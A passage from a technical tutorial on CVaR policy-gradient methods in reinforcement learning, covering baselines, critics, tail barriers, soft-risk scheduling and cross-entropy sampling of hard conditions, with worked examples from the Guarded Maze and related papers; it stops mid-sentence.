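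*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar gradient estimate, but it averages the scores of only the successful samples instead of using the worst episodes. The usual argument for baselines does not apply directly there, because the estimate divides by the number of successes, which is random. The paper instead subtracts the average score over all samples, which has an expectation of zero and so leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In practice, this reduced the variance. Moving b away from q in the CVaR estimate similarly adds (q − b)/alpha times the average score of the whole batch.

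### How much a different constant helps

The best constant follows from the formula. Write D for the shortfall (q − R)^+, and let s1 and s2 be the averages of D and D² within the tail. An episode's weight is then proportional to q − b − D. If the size of the score is independent of the return, the noise is smallest when b makes the average weight zero, so the best b is the average capped return:

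b = q − alpha × s1

Compared with b = q, this lowers the second moment of the weights from alpha × s2 to alpha × s2 − alpha² × s1², a saving of

alpha × s1² / s2

For an exponential tail, s2 is twice s1², so the saving is alpha/2, or 2.5% at alpha = 0.05 and 0.5% at alpha = 0.01. Since s1² can't exceed s2, the saving is at most alpha for any tail shape.

The gain is small because q is close to the best constant baseline. At alpha = 0.05, the capped return equals q in 95% of episodes. On the short path of the Guarded Maze, the best baseline is −35.6, while q is −34. The gain can be larger in risk-neutral training, where the returns are not concentrated at one value. If they are spread evenly between 100 and 110, moving the baseline from 110 to 105 lowers the second moment by 75%.

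A constant baseline can help much more if bad episodes come from unusual actions, because an unlikely action has a large score. Suppose the mean squared size of the score is w times as large in the tail as over all episodes. If score size and shortfall are independent within the tail, the best constant removes a fraction alpha × w × s1²/s2 of the second moment. For example, suppose the policy in a one-step problem takes a risky action 5% of the time, and these episodes make up the whole tail at alpha = 0.05. The score on the preference for that action is 0.95 when the agent takes it and −0.05 otherwise, so w is 19. If the tail is exponential, the best constant then removes 47.5% of the second moment.

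The Guarded Maze is closer to the first case. If an agent always takes the short path, whether an episode ends in the tail depends on the guard and the toll, which are unrelated to how unusual the agent's actions were.

### A critic for the capped return

A baseline can also vary from state to state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard form for risk-neutral training, in which a critic predicts the future return from the current state and the learner subtracts this prediction. The learner also credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. Neither technique changes the expected gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the current action. Given the past, the score of that action averages to zero, so the learner can subtract anything already determined before the action without changing the expected gradient.

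A critic for CVaR has to predict the capped return, and for this the state alone is not enough. An agent one move from the goal will probably finish above the quantile if it has lost five points so far, and far below it if it has lost 83. The critic therefore needs the reward so far as a second input. Writing v for its prediction and score(t) for the score of the action at step t, the gradient becomes

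∇CVaR = E[ sum over t of score(t) × (min(R, q) − v(state at t, reward before t)) ] / alpha

A poor critic makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as q is correct and v does not depend on the action at t.

Wang and colleagues use a recursion from which a critic can learn such predictions. They track a budget that starts at q and falls by each reward. Let V(state, budget) be the expected amount by which future rewards fall short of the remaining budget. At the end of an episode, V is the remaining budget if that is positive and zero otherwise. At every earlier step, V is the average of V at the next step, with the budget reduced by the reward just received. The critic's prediction is v = q − V. Training on this recursion uses every step of every episode, including good episodes.

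Suppose an agent in the Guarded Maze takes three steps and loses 80 points to a toll, leaving it at −83. It then walks to the goal, collects 16 points and finishes at about −70. With q at −34, CVaR-PG assigns the full shortfall of 36 points to every action in the episode, including the sensible moves after the toll. If the learner credits actions only with later rewards, those moves get credit for the 13-point improvement from −83 to −70. With a critic that correctly predicts a finish of −70, they get roughly zero, because they went as expected. The agent doesn't learn to avoid the moves that took it to the goal in either of these two cases.

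The reward the agent has already received, capped at q, is a baseline of this kind because it is fixed before the next action. A good critic subtracts this amount and also the predictable part of the future reward.

The estimate for the move into the guarded zone remains noisy because the environment draws the toll after that move, and no baseline can account for it. To remove this noise, the learner can replace the actual outcome with the critic's prediction for the state after the move, which pools tolls from many earlier episodes. This introduces bias whenever the prediction is wrong, and the critic still has to learn about rare tolls from the few episodes that contain them.

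A critic therefore does not remove the dependence on alpha. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* tests methods on a four-by-four grid with costly icy tiles, with 30 runs per method. One method that constrains CVaR used a critic, but the relative noise of its gradient still grew as the permitted probability shrank.

*Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) uses predictions to reweight rewards. At each step, a model estimates the probability that the episode will end in the tail, given the new state and the total reward so far. The algorithm multiplies that step's reward by this probability and applies an ordinary policy gradient to the reweighted rewards. If two episodes are identical up to some step, their rewards up to that point get the same weights, even if only one episode ends in the tail. CVaR-PG would use all of that episode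 and discard the other.

Replacing a yes-or-no outcome with its predicted probability is a standard way to reduce variance. Learning the probabilities is an ordinary prediction task, with every episode labeled by whether it ended in the tail. But the policy also influences these probabilities, so a gradient that treats them as fixed misses part of the policy's effect. Kim and Min add correction terms for this, each with a multiplier that the user has to set or the algorithm has to learn.

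*Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) applies the idea to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and derives the policy from those values. Its "predictive tail value function" satisfies a recursion much like the risk-neutral one, so the method can also learn from all episodes.

### CVaR-PPO and the cost of selecting first

Adding a critic to CVaR-PG is easy to get wrong. *Return Capping* attributes the poor results of plain CVaR-PG partly to its lack of a critic and its use of the whole episode's return for every action. The paper introduces CVaR-PPO as a stronger comparison. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that has a critic, makes several passes over each batch, and limits how much the policy can change. CVaR-PPO selects the worst fraction alpha of episodes, then updates both the policy and the critic on those episodes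 alone.

An episode's actions affect whether it falls in the worst fraction, so actions that lead to bad outcomes are over-represented among the selected episodes. As a result, the score no longer averages to zero in a given state, and subtracting a critic's prediction changes the expected gradient. This is the same error as leaving out the quantile in CVaR-PG, except that the wrong baseline now varies with the state.

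The error can reverse the update. Suppose a one-step problem has two equally likely actions, A and B, and q is −40 at alpha = 0.05. Action A accounts for 80% of the tail episodes, with an average return of −50, and B for 20%, with an average of −60, so 8% of A's episodes fall in the tail and 2% of B's. Averaged over all uses of each action, the shortfall below q is 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 for A and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 for B, so a step along the CVaR gradient makes B more likely.

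A critic fitted to the tail episodes alone predicts their average return, −52. A's tail returns are on average 2 points better than this, and B's are 8 points worse. The first CVaR-PPO update therefore makes A more likely, although A causes four times as many bad episodes as B. If every tail episode had used the same action, the differences between their returns and the critic's prediction would average to zero, so the expected update would not make that action less likely.

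CVaR-PPO nevertheless did better than plain CVaR-PG in some environments. In problems with many steps, its critic can reduce noise and help identify which part of an episode went wrong. But the bias comes from selecting episodes before fitting the critic, and more data would not remove it. A critic fitted to the capped returns of all episodes would predict −40.6 in the example, and the expected update would correctly favour B.

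## Blindness to success: when the gradient vanishes

Baselines and critics reduce the noise in the CVaR gradient, but they can't improve a policy whose true gradient is zero. The gradient can be zero even when the policy is far from optimal and half of its episodes succeed. Greenberg and colleagues describe how CVaR-PG reaches this state and prove that it is unlikely to leave it.

### The tail barrier

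A policy has a beta-tail barrier if its quantiles at every level up to beta are equal, meaning that the worst fraction beta of its episodes all have the same return. For example, if 25% of a policy's episodes return −32 and none return less, it has a 0.25-tail barrier.

If the barrier is wider than alpha, every term in the CVaR-PG gradient is zero. At alpha = 0.05, the quantile q in this example is −32. Episodes that return more than −32 are outside the tail, so their weight is zero. Episodes that return exactly −32 are in the tail, but their weight is proportional to R − q, which is also zero.

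This is not an estimation error. A small change to the policy still leaves far more than 5% of episodes at −32, so the CVaR really does stay the same. Suppose that an agent's episodes return −32 when it fails and 2 when it succeeds:

| Failed episodes | Average return | CVaR at alpha = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −28.6 | −32 |
| 50% | −15 | −32 |
| 6% | 0 | −32 |
| 4% | 0.6 | −25.2 |
| 2% | 1.3 | −11.6 |
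| 0% | 2 | 2 |

The agent could cut its failure rate from 90% to 6% without raising its CVaR at all. Only the last five percentage points count.

A different baseline does not help either. The capped form of the gradient replaces every episode's return with min(R, −32) = −32, so subtracting any constant b leaves the same number for every episode. That number multiplies scores that average to zero, so the expected gradient is zero for any b, and changing b affects only the noise in the estimate.

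If the returns of failed episodes varied slightly, the objective would have a small gradient. With a standard deviation of one point around −32, cutting failures from 90% to 50% would raise the CVaR by about 0.3 points, while the average return would rise by 13.6. Adding a little noise to the returns, as Tamar and colleagues suggest for discrete rewards, creates a similar gradient. An optimiser that rescales small gradients, such as Adam, could in principle follow it.

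### The chance of escape

In a finite batch, the number of episodes at the barrier varies. If it happens to fall below alpha × N, the estimated quantile lies above the barrier and the failed episodes get negative weights. Theorem 1 of Greenberg and colleagues bounds the probability that this happens at least once in n updates, given a beta-tail barrier with beta greater than alpha:

P(escape) ≤ n × exp(−2N(beta − alpha)²)

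The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample proportion is likely to stray from its expected value. On average, a fraction beta of the batch is at the barrier, and an escape requires that fraction to drop to alpha or less. Otherwise, the gradient is exactly zero, so the policy doesn't change and the next batch comes from the same distribution. Adding up the escape probabilities over n updates gives the factor n.

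With N = 400, alpha = 0.05 and beta = 0.25, the exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32. Over a million updates, the bound is 10^6 × exp(−32), or about 10^−8.

Narrow barriers are much less of a problem. At beta = 0.06 the exponent is −0.08, so the bound is 0.92 for one update and more than 1 for two, which is too loose to be useful. A direct calculation shows that a batch of 400 contains 24 failed episodes on average, and that about one batch in six contains fewer than 20, few enough for a nonzero update.

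Training can also escape by chance when batches are small. With 20 episodes and alpha = 0.1, the second-lowest return is the estimated quantile, so escape is possible only if at most one episode fails. At beta = 0.25, this happens in 2.4% of batches, or about once in 40 updates. With 400 episodes and the same alpha and beta, the upper bound on this probability is about 10^−8 per update.

When the true gradient is zero, a larger batch, the usual remedy for a noisy gradient, makes it harder for the policy to start improving. The updates then come from errors in the estimated quantile, and they tend to push the policy away from the failed episodes. A larger batch reduces these errors and brings the estimated gradient closer to zero.

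### What happened in the Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues trained CVaR-PG in the Guarded Maze with 400 episodes per batch and alpha = 0.05. At the start, about 70% of episodes took the short path past the guard and about 10% took the long path, so about 20% never reached the goal.

CVaR-PG quickly learned to avoid the short path because of its occasional large tolls. This made the other paths more likely, and by about the 15th batch up to half of the episodes took the long path, which has the best CVaR. But none of these episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so none of them directly affected the policy.

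The maze's rewards explain why. An episode that reaches the goal without paying a toll returns at least 16 − 32 = −16, so it can't enter the worst 5% while more than 5% of episodes fail with −32. Only an episode that pays a toll can return less than −32. Once the quantile had settled at −32, only episodes with tolls could have a nonzero weight, and CVaR-PG was making these rarer with every update.

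After about ten updates, the worst 5% of episodes in most batches all returned −32, so the gradient was zero. The policy kept changing for a while because Adam, the optimiser in this experiment, carries over momentum from earlier gradients. But those gradients had pushed the policy towards the behaviour that created the barrier, so the momentum did not help the agent escape. By the 30th batch, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal. For a barrier this wide, the theorem bounds the chance of escape at about 10^−251 per update.

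During training, the agent sampled its actions from the policy, so it sometimes reached the goal by luck. In the final tests, it always took the most probable action and never reached the goal. It had learned to avoid the guard in the lower-left part of the maze, but not what to do afterwards.

Risk-neutral pre-training does not solve the problem, because it favours the short path. CVaR-PG could still teach the agent to avoid that path, but by then the agent would rarely try the long one.

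### Bad luck and bad actions

An episode's return depends on both the agent's actions and the conditions it encountered. CVaR-PG selects episodes by return alone, so it doesn't distinguish a good action in bad conditions from a bad action in ordinary ones. *Return Capping* treats this as a separate problem from the vanishing gradient because it can slow or misdirect learning even when there is no barrier.

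Suppose a driver in training crashes because of clumsy steering in 10% of episodes, and the car in front brakes hard in 2%. At alpha = 0.05, nearly all the worst episodes are steering crashes, so the driver learns very little about hard braking until it has learned to steer. An episode in which the driver handles hard braking well would be especially useful, but its return is good, so it gets no weight in the gradient.

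A betting game in *Return Capping* shows how this can lead to a bad policy. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. It can stake any multiple of an eighth of its tokens, including nothing. At alpha = 0.2, CVaR-PG learned to bet almost nothing, which gave a CVaR close to zero. Staking an eighth of its tokens every time would give a CVaR of about 1.2, because six favourable bets usually make up for a loss or two.

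The agent can't learn to bet regularly through gradual changes. A policy that almost never bets has a quantile of zero. If it occasionally stakes two tokens, the wins are above the quantile and have no effect, while the losses enter the tail and make betting less likely. The gradient is correct here too, because betting occasionally gives a lower CVaR than never betting. The policy is at a local optimum, and the agent would have to start betting regularly to reach a better one.

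CVaR-PG was also too cautious in Greenberg and colleagues' server-allocation task, where rare surges in demand cause long waits. The agent learned to run eight servers at all times, although four are enough for ordinary demand. Its costs in the worst 1% of episodes were still higher than those of an agent that normally ran five and added more during a surge.

### Is the maze a special case?

*Return Capping* objects to the 32-point limit on step penalties. The limit does help explain why the agent gave up the short path for a policy that achieves nothing, but the barrier arises because every failed episode runs for the same number of steps and so gets the same return. Without the limit, failed episodes would still tie, at about −160, even further below the successful episodes. In the paper's version of the maze without the limit, none of the six CVaR-PG runs learned to reach the goal.

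Two other papers found the same problem in a simpler maze with a penalty of one point for every step. Luo and colleagues plotted the returns of a randomly initialised policy and found that the lower tail was flat before training had any effect, because all episodes that reached neither the goal nor the risky square had the same return. Luo and Delage trained CVaR-PG in this maze with alpha = 0.1 and only 20 episodes per batch, and it still failed. Small batches help only when the barrier is fairly narrow. With these settings, if half the episodes fail, the chance of a nonzero update is about 2 in 100,000.

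CVaR-PG did work in another of Luo and Delage's tests, balancing a pendulum, where it learned slowly but reliably avoided the risky region. The agent earns a reward for every step the pendulum stays up, so even poor episodes have different returns depending on how long they last. This probably kept the tail from going flat.

A flat objective does not require a maze, or even more than one decision. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*, give an example with two options. One costs 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and the other always costs 0.5. If the agent picks the risky option with probability p, the average cost is 0.5 + 0.3p, which falls steadily as p falls. The average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes is

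- 1, if p is at least 0.125
- 0.5 + 4p, if p is below 0.125

An agent that starts with a random p therefore has a zero gradient seven times out of eight, even though the second option has both a better average and a better CVaR.

Huang and colleagues mostly analyze dynamic CVaR, which applies the risk measure at every step and matches the CVaR of the total return when there is only one step. When a policy gradient method maximizes the average return under standard conditions, it stops improving only once it has found the best policy. They prove that this is not always true for dynamic CVaR. Their bound on how far the final policy can be from the best one grows in proportion to 1/alpha, and some problems reach the bound exactly.

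Returns can also tie when rewards are continuous. Jeong and Hong (2026) found this in a financial problem in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*. The agent holds an option that it can exercise on one of ten dates, and the payoff is the amount by which the highest of several asset prices exceeds 100. They ran CVaR-PG ten times on each of 12 versions of the problem, with alpha = 0.2. In 13 of the 120 runs, including three of the ten on one version, the agent learned to exercise almost immediately.

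In that version, the assets all start at 110, so a policy that always exercises at once earns exactly 10 in every episode. All returns are then equal, and the gradient is zero. The reported results fit this explanation. The best method had a CVaR of about 42, and seven runs at 42 and three at 10 would average 32.4, close to the 32.2 that CVaR-PG achieved. But ties may not be the only cause. Jeong and Hong show that the scores can shrink to zero as this kind of policy becomes nearly deterministic, which would also stop learning.

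Exercising the option does not affect asset prices, so their own method can calculate what exercising on each of the other dates would have paid and learn from those payoffs as well. An agent in a maze can't do this because it can't calculate where a different move would have led.

### Distributional methods

Distributional reinforcement learning takes a different approach from policy gradients. It learns the whole distribution of returns that can follow each action, using data from all episodes, so one might expect it to avoid blindness to success. Greenberg and colleagues tested this in the Guarded Maze with QR-DQN, which represents each distribution by its quantiles:

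| Method | Average return | CVaR at alpha = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard QR-DQN (risk-neutral) | 3 | −73 |
| QR-DQN using CVaR only in the final tests | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN using CVaR in training and tests | −32 | −32 |

None of these beat the CVaR of −32 that CVaR-PG achieved. Using CVaR only in the final tests fails because the learned distributions are correct only if the agent keeps following its risk-neutral policy, and it stops doing so once it chooses actions by CVaR. Using CVaR throughout avoids this mismatch but gave the same result as CVaR-PG. Greenberg and colleagues conclude that blindness to success is a general limitation of risk-averse reinforcement learning, because these methods also choose actions according to the lowest returns instead of the hardest conditions.

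The experiment does not fully establish this. QR-DQN updates its estimate for each action from its estimates for the next state, so a single success could gradually improve the estimates along the whole route. The zero-gradient argument does not apply directly to such a method, and poor exploration may have caused the failure. Choosing the action with the highest CVaR at every step is also known to be flawed. Luo and colleagues cite counterexamples in which this rule finds the best policy for neither static nor dynamic CVaR.

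### Optimistic exploration

If the agent never learns from good strategies, one remedy is to make it try unfamiliar actions deliberately. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, do this with a distributional method that assumes the best about actions it has rarely tried. Let F(x) be the estimated probability that the return after an action is at most x, and let n be the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. For every x below the highest possible return, the method replaces F(x) with

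max(0, F(x) − c/√n)

After n attempts, this method moves a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. The agent then chooses the action with the highest CVaR under these optimistic estimates. With c = 1 and 16 attempts, the worst 25% of outcomes move to the top, so at alpha = 0.25 the CVaR becomes the average of the second-worst quarter. The adjustment shrinks as the agent gains experience.

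A flat tail weakens this effect. If every attempt so far has returned −32, the CVaR does not change until the shift exceeds 1 − alpha, which is 0.95 at alpha = 0.05. With c = 1, only an action tried once benefits. A larger c would extend the benefit to actions tried more often, and optimism about untried actions later in the route can also raise the estimates for earlier actions.

Keramati and colleagues prove that the estimates converge for a fixed policy in a problem with finitely many states and actions. If c is large enough, then with high probability the resulting CVaR is at least as high as the true one at every risk level. They do not prove that the method finds a good policy.

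They tested it at alpha = 0.25 on three simulated problems: when to replace a machine, how to treat HIV, and how much insulin to give people with diabetes. In the machine problem, the best policy for CVaR is to wait through a chain of 25 states and replace the machine at the last one. An agent is unlikely to discover this policy through random exploration. The optimistic method quickly reached the best possible CVaR there, and it generally learned faster than versions that explored by occasionally taking random actions. In the diabetes simulator, it also reduced the share of training episodes with dangerous blood sugar levels for all three test patients, in one case from 11.2% to 4.2%.

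These experiments do not show whether optimism would solve the Guarded Maze. They did not include CVaR-PG or a risk level as low as 0.05, and the method chooses the action with the highest CVaR at each step, an approach that Luo and colleagues criticise. Optimistic exploration will also lead the agent to try actions that turn out badly. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where bad outcomes during learning are undesirable but not catastrophic.

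## Soft-risk scheduling

Optimistic exploration changes which actions the agent tries. Soft risk changes how many episodes count as bad. Greenberg and colleagues start training at a risk level of 1, where every episode counts, and lower the level gradually to its target. Out of M updates in total, update m uses the level

alpha' = max( alpha, 1 − (1 − alpha) × m / (rho × M) )

Here rho is the share of training during which the level falls, which they set to 0.8. The rest of CVaR-PG stays the same, with alpha' in place of alpha. In the Guarded Maze, alpha is 0.05 and M is 250, so the level falls by 0.00475 per update for 200 updates and then stays at the target for the last 50:

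| Update | alpha' | Tail episodes in a batch of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7625 | 305 |
| 100 | 0.525 | 210 |
| 150 | 0.2875 | 115 |
| 200 to 250 | 0.05 | 20 |

When alpha' is near 1, the estimated quantile is close to the best return in the batch, so CVaR-PG is almost a risk-neutral policy gradient with a poor baseline. In the earlier batch of ten episodes, subtracting the best return (16) instead of the average (−4) makes the average squared weight 2.6 times as large. The capped form of the gradient allows a better baseline, which would remove this extra noise.

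### Getting past a tail barrier

A tail barrier stops learning only if it is wider than the current risk level. Near alpha' = 1, almost every episode would have to return the same low amount. Consider again the agent whose episodes return −32 when it fails and 2 when it succeeds. If it fails in a fraction p of episodes, and p is below alpha', then

CVaR at alpha' = 2 − 34 × p / alpha'

Suppose half of a policy's episodes fail. At alpha = 0.05, the objective is flat. At alpha' = 1, cutting failures by one percentage point raises the objective by 0.34 points, and at alpha' = 0.525 it raises it by 0.65. The incentive to succeed therefore grows as alpha' falls, but disappears if alpha' drops below the failure rate.

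This gives the agent until about update 105 to improve if it fails in half of its episodes, and until about update 168 if it fails in 20%. If the barrier were 90% wide, as it was with CVaR-PG in the maze, learning would stop at about update 21. The schedule makes such a wide barrier unlikely, because the early updates favour reaching the goal as well as avoiding tolls.

Greenberg and colleagues call their schedule a heuristic because it follows a fixed timetable regardless of the failure rate. They leave an adaptive version to future work and say that choosing the risk levels most likely to prevent blindness to success would require tighter probability bounds.

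### A deliberate bias

While alpha' is above alpha, the gradient estimate is for the wrong objective. This bias is intentional, and larger batches do not reduce it. The convergence theorem for CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues' full algorithm, therefore covers only the final phase, when alpha' equals alpha. In the theorem, the earlier updates only determine the starting policy for that phase. The theorem guarantees convergence from there to a local optimum, under much the same conditions as for CVaR-PG, but it does not guarantee that the schedule leads to a good optimum. It also assumes continuous returns, which rules out tail barriers, so the evidence that scheduling overcomes them is the argument above and experiments.

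Jeong and Hong also use a schedule that gradually lowers the risk level in DIOS, their method for deciding when to exercise a financial option. They prove that the gradient in DIOS becomes small on average with enough updates and large enough batches, but only for a fixed risk level. They list analyzing the schedule as an open problem.

### Scheduling alone in the Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues tested the schedule by itself by training SoR, a version of CeSoR that does not sample hard conditions more often. Unlike CVaR-PG, SoR used episodes that took the long path. But the high alpha' early in training made the agent less averse to risk, and it came to prefer the short path. By the time alpha' was low enough for the agent to learn to avoid the short path, it no longer tried the long one and so could not learn to take it.

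The researchers kept the policy with the best validation CVaR, which for SoR came early in training. They suggest this explains the agent's erratic routes in the final tests. SoR's average return and CVaR were also lower than CeSoR's in the driving and server-allocation tasks.

The earlier hand calculation for the maze helps explain why the agent doesn't switch in time. By that estimate, always taking the long path gives the higher CVaR once alpha' falls below roughly three quarters, at about update 50. But an agent that has already settled on the short path has no incentive to change for about another 120 updates.

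If an agent always takes the short path, 80% of its episodes meet no guard, so the quantile stays at the toll-free return of 10.4 as long as alpha' is above 0.2. An episode on the long path returns about 2, which is 8.4 points short of the quantile, while an episode on the short path falls short by only 6.4 points on average. The update therefore makes the long path less likely, even though always taking it would give a better CVaR. The two average shortfalls become equal, at about 5.9 points, only when alpha' has fallen to about 0.185, at about update 172.

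By then the agent rarely takes the long path, and the gradient towards it is proportional to how often it does. An agent that still mixed the two paths could switch earlier. If we ignore failed episodes, it would need to take the long path in about 42% of episodes to switch at update 100, or 13% at update 150. The agent took it in only about 10% of episodes at the start of training, and the first 50 updates favour the short path.

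### The risk-neutral trap

*Return Capping* argues more generally that if the best risk-neutral policy and the best CVaR policy are very different, gradually lowering the risk level may leave the agent stuck at the risk-neutral one. The paper does not test soft risk, but the SoR result supports this objection. One of the paper's experiments also supports it, since agents trained with a high cap on returns settled on the short path in both versions of the maze. In the capped form of the gradient, a high cap corresponds to an early stage of the schedule.

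Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that soft risk reduces risk aversion, and say the sampler has to restore it by making hard conditions more common in training. The learner can then use good episodes from the start, but it trains in a more dangerous environment. By the hand calculation, the maze would need to be only slightly more dangerous. The long path has the better average return once the mean toll exceeds 8.4 points per episode, which requires a guard in about 26% of episodes instead of 20%.

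This answer is incomplete because CeSoR also multiplies each episode's contribution by an importance weight, the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the sampler. Exact weights would cancel the effect of the harder conditions on the expected gradient, so the sampler would reduce noise but add no risk aversion. Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so the most heavily oversampled conditions keep some extra influence. In their experiment, the schedule and sampler together did find the long path.

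A schedule can also work without a sampler, as Jeong and Hong found in their option problem. DIOS uses a risk level of 1 for the first quarter of its 6,000 updates, lowers it steadily to 0.2 over the next half, and keeps it there for the last quarter. They compared this with using 0.2 throughout, in ten runs on each of 12 versions of the problem:

| Versions of the problem | Runs that learned to exercise almost immediately, without the schedule |
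|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 6 | 2 of 10 on each |
| 5 | none |

With the schedule, no run failed in this way. The schedule raised the average CVaR from 10 to about 42 in the worst-affected version, but by about half a point or less in the five versions where no run had failed without it.

At the target level, the runs with a schedule also used the third-lowest of 20 returns as the quantile, while the runs without one used the fourth-lowest. A floating-point rounding error probably caused this mismatch, which may have affected the results slightly but is unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points.

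The risk-neutral policy also had a poor CVaR in this problem. Agents trained with the same network to maximise the average payoff had a CVaR 6 to 11 points lower than DIOS. Even so, DIOS did not get stuck at the risk-neutral policy. One likely reason is that an agent can change its exercise decisions gradually, whereas the maze forces it to choose between two separate routes. DIOS also keeps learning about exercise dates it rarely chooses, while an agent in the maze has no data about a path it has stopped taking.

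### EPOpt and the sudden switch

The idea of starting with all episodes is older than soft risk. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained simulated robots to cope with errors in their simulator. For each update, they drew 240 versions of the simulator with different physical properties, such as robot mass and ground friction. They ran one episode in each and updated the policy using only the worst fraction of episodes.

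When this fraction was small, selecting the worst episodes from the start of training made learning unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggested that the selection puts more emphasis on penalising poor episodes, and so may limit the exploration needed to find good ones. Another possible problem is that their method fitted its baseline only to the selected episodes, which can bias the gradient, as in CVaR-PPO.

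Their solution was to use all episodes at first and then switch directly to the target level. In a comparison of several risk levels, the switch came after 100 of 200 updates. These were the results for the usual risk-neutral setting and two lower levels:

| Risk level after the switch | Average return | 10th percentile of returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no switch) | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 |
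| 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Training on the worst 10% more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the average by only 5%. Training on the worst 5% instead made both figures slightly worse. The sudden switch probably worked because a robot that moves well in most versions of the simulator already has much of what it needs in the difficult ones. In the Guarded Maze, by contrast, risk-neutral pre-training taught the agent a route it later had to abandon.

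### How fast to lower the level

A slower schedule gives the agent more time to reduce its failure rate, but less time to train on the actual target. In *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents in simulated StarCraft battles began with a preference for risk, which encouraged them to try actions with a chance of a very good outcome, and then moved gradually to a specified risk level. This helped most in some of the hardest battles, where agents need to explore more. Among the schedule lengths tested, however, longer ones gave worse results, because the agents kept exploring instead of settling on a strategy.

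Some later methods adjust the risk level during training in other ways. *Curiosity & Entropy Driven Unsupervised RL in Multiple Environments* (2024) trains agents to explore several environments without rewards. Its objective is the CVaR of entropy, a measure of how widely the agent explores. The researchers tried raising alpha, lowering it, and recalculating it from a percentile during training. They justify lowering it by arguing that an agent should tolerate fewer bad outcomes as it improves.

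*DRL-ORA* (2023) adapts the risk level in distributional reinforcement learning. Part of its analysis covers a rule that selects the most cautious risk level at which CVaR still meets a target. For soft risk, a similar rule would set alpha' to the smallest fraction of worst episodes whose average return is at least a chosen value.

Such a rule would prevent the barrier in the example with returns of −32 and 2. If the chosen value is −20, alpha' is 0.77 when half of the episodes fail and 0.15 when 10% fail. Any chosen value above −32 keeps alpha' above the failure rate, so the gradient never vanishes.

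The risk-neutral trap would remain, though. For an agent on the short path of the Guarded Maze, a value of −20 would hold alpha' at about 0.21, just too high for the updates to favour the long path. The value would have to be below about −24 to let the agent switch, and above −32 to prevent the barrier. Whoever set up the training would probably not know this range in advance.

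## Cross-entropy sampling of hard conditions

Soft risk changes which episodes the learner uses, but hard conditions stay as rare as before. In one of Greenberg and colleagues' tests, an agent follows an erratic driver who brakes hard in only about 4% of episodes. Their full algorithm, CeSoR, therefore also samples hard conditions more often and corrects the gradient for the change in sampling.

### Luck as a context

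The method starts by splitting the randomness of an episode in two. The context, C, holds conditions that do not depend on the agent's actions, and it comes from a known distribution D0. Everything else, including the agent's own random choices, follows once the context is fixed:

P(C and episode) = D0(C) × P(episode | C)

In the Guarded Maze, the context is whether a guard is present and how large the toll is. In the driving task, it is the other driver's sequence of actions. For a self-driving car that collects data on real roads, it could be the hour of the day.

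The sampler draws contexts from a different distribution, D, which belongs to the same family as D0 but has other parameters. In the maze, these parameters are the probability of a guard and the mean toll. The policy and the environment's response to a given context stay the same, so they cancel when we divide an episode's original probability by its new one. What remains is the importance weight:

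w = D0(C) / D(C)

Multiplying each episode's contribution by w leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The learner can calculate w from the two context distributions, without a model of the rest of the environment. The agent never observes the context. The sampler starts without knowledge of which contexts are hard and has to infer this from the returns.

Choosing hard contexts also produces more episodes in which the agent copes well with them, for example by taking the long path when a guard is present.

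### What perfect tail sampling would achieve

Greenberg and colleagues first work out how much a learner could gain by sampling directly from the worst episodes. As in the earlier variance formula, X is an episode's score times R − q, and the learner knows q exactly.

In the tail distribution, an episode with original probability P has probability P/alpha if its return is at or below q, and zero otherwise. Its importance weight is therefore P divided by P/alpha, which is alpha for every episode. Each of the N episodes now adds alpha × X/(alpha × N) = X/N, and the expected value is still the CVaR gradient. The two variances are:

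- ordinary sampling: { E[ |X|² | R ≤ q ] / alpha − |∇CVaR|² } / N
- tail sampling: { E[ |X|² | R ≤ q ] − |∇CVaR|² } / N

Alpha times the first variance has the same leading term as the second variance, but subtracts only alpha × |∇CVaR|² instead of the full |∇CVaR|². Since alpha is at most 1, the second variance is at most alpha times the first (Proposition 1 of the CeSoR paper). At alpha = 0.05, a gradient estimate from 400 tail episodes therefore has no more variance than one from 8,000 ordinary episodes.

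The gain is larger, for example, when tail shortfalls follow an exponential distribution and all tail episodes have the same score. The mean of |X|² in the tail is then twice |∇CVaR|², and the variance falls from 39 |∇CVaR|²/N to |∇CVaR|²/N.

No real sampler can reach this limit, because whether an episode falls in the tail also depends on the agent's actions, and the sampler controls only the context. The proposition also assumes a perfect estimate of q. If the estimate is too high, the learner counts some episodes that the exact tail distribution would never produce, and their importance weights have no upper bound, so Greenberg and colleagues use only distributions that can still produce every original context.

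### The cross-entropy update

The cross-entropy method comes from the simulation of rare events. It looks for the member of the family closest to the tail distribution, where the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the tail of the difference between the two log-probabilities. The only part of this average that depends on the sampler's parameters is the log-probability of the contexts. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as fitting the family to the contexts of bad episodes by maximum likelihood. Because the current sampler produced those contexts, each one counts in proportion to its importance weight:

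new parameters = the ones that maximise the sum of w × log D(C) over episodes at or below a threshold

For common distribution families, the solution is a weighted average over the selected episodes. In the maze, the new guard probability is the weighted share of those episodes that had a guard, and the new mean toll is their weighted average toll.

With 400 episodes per batch, one update of CeSoR goes as follows:

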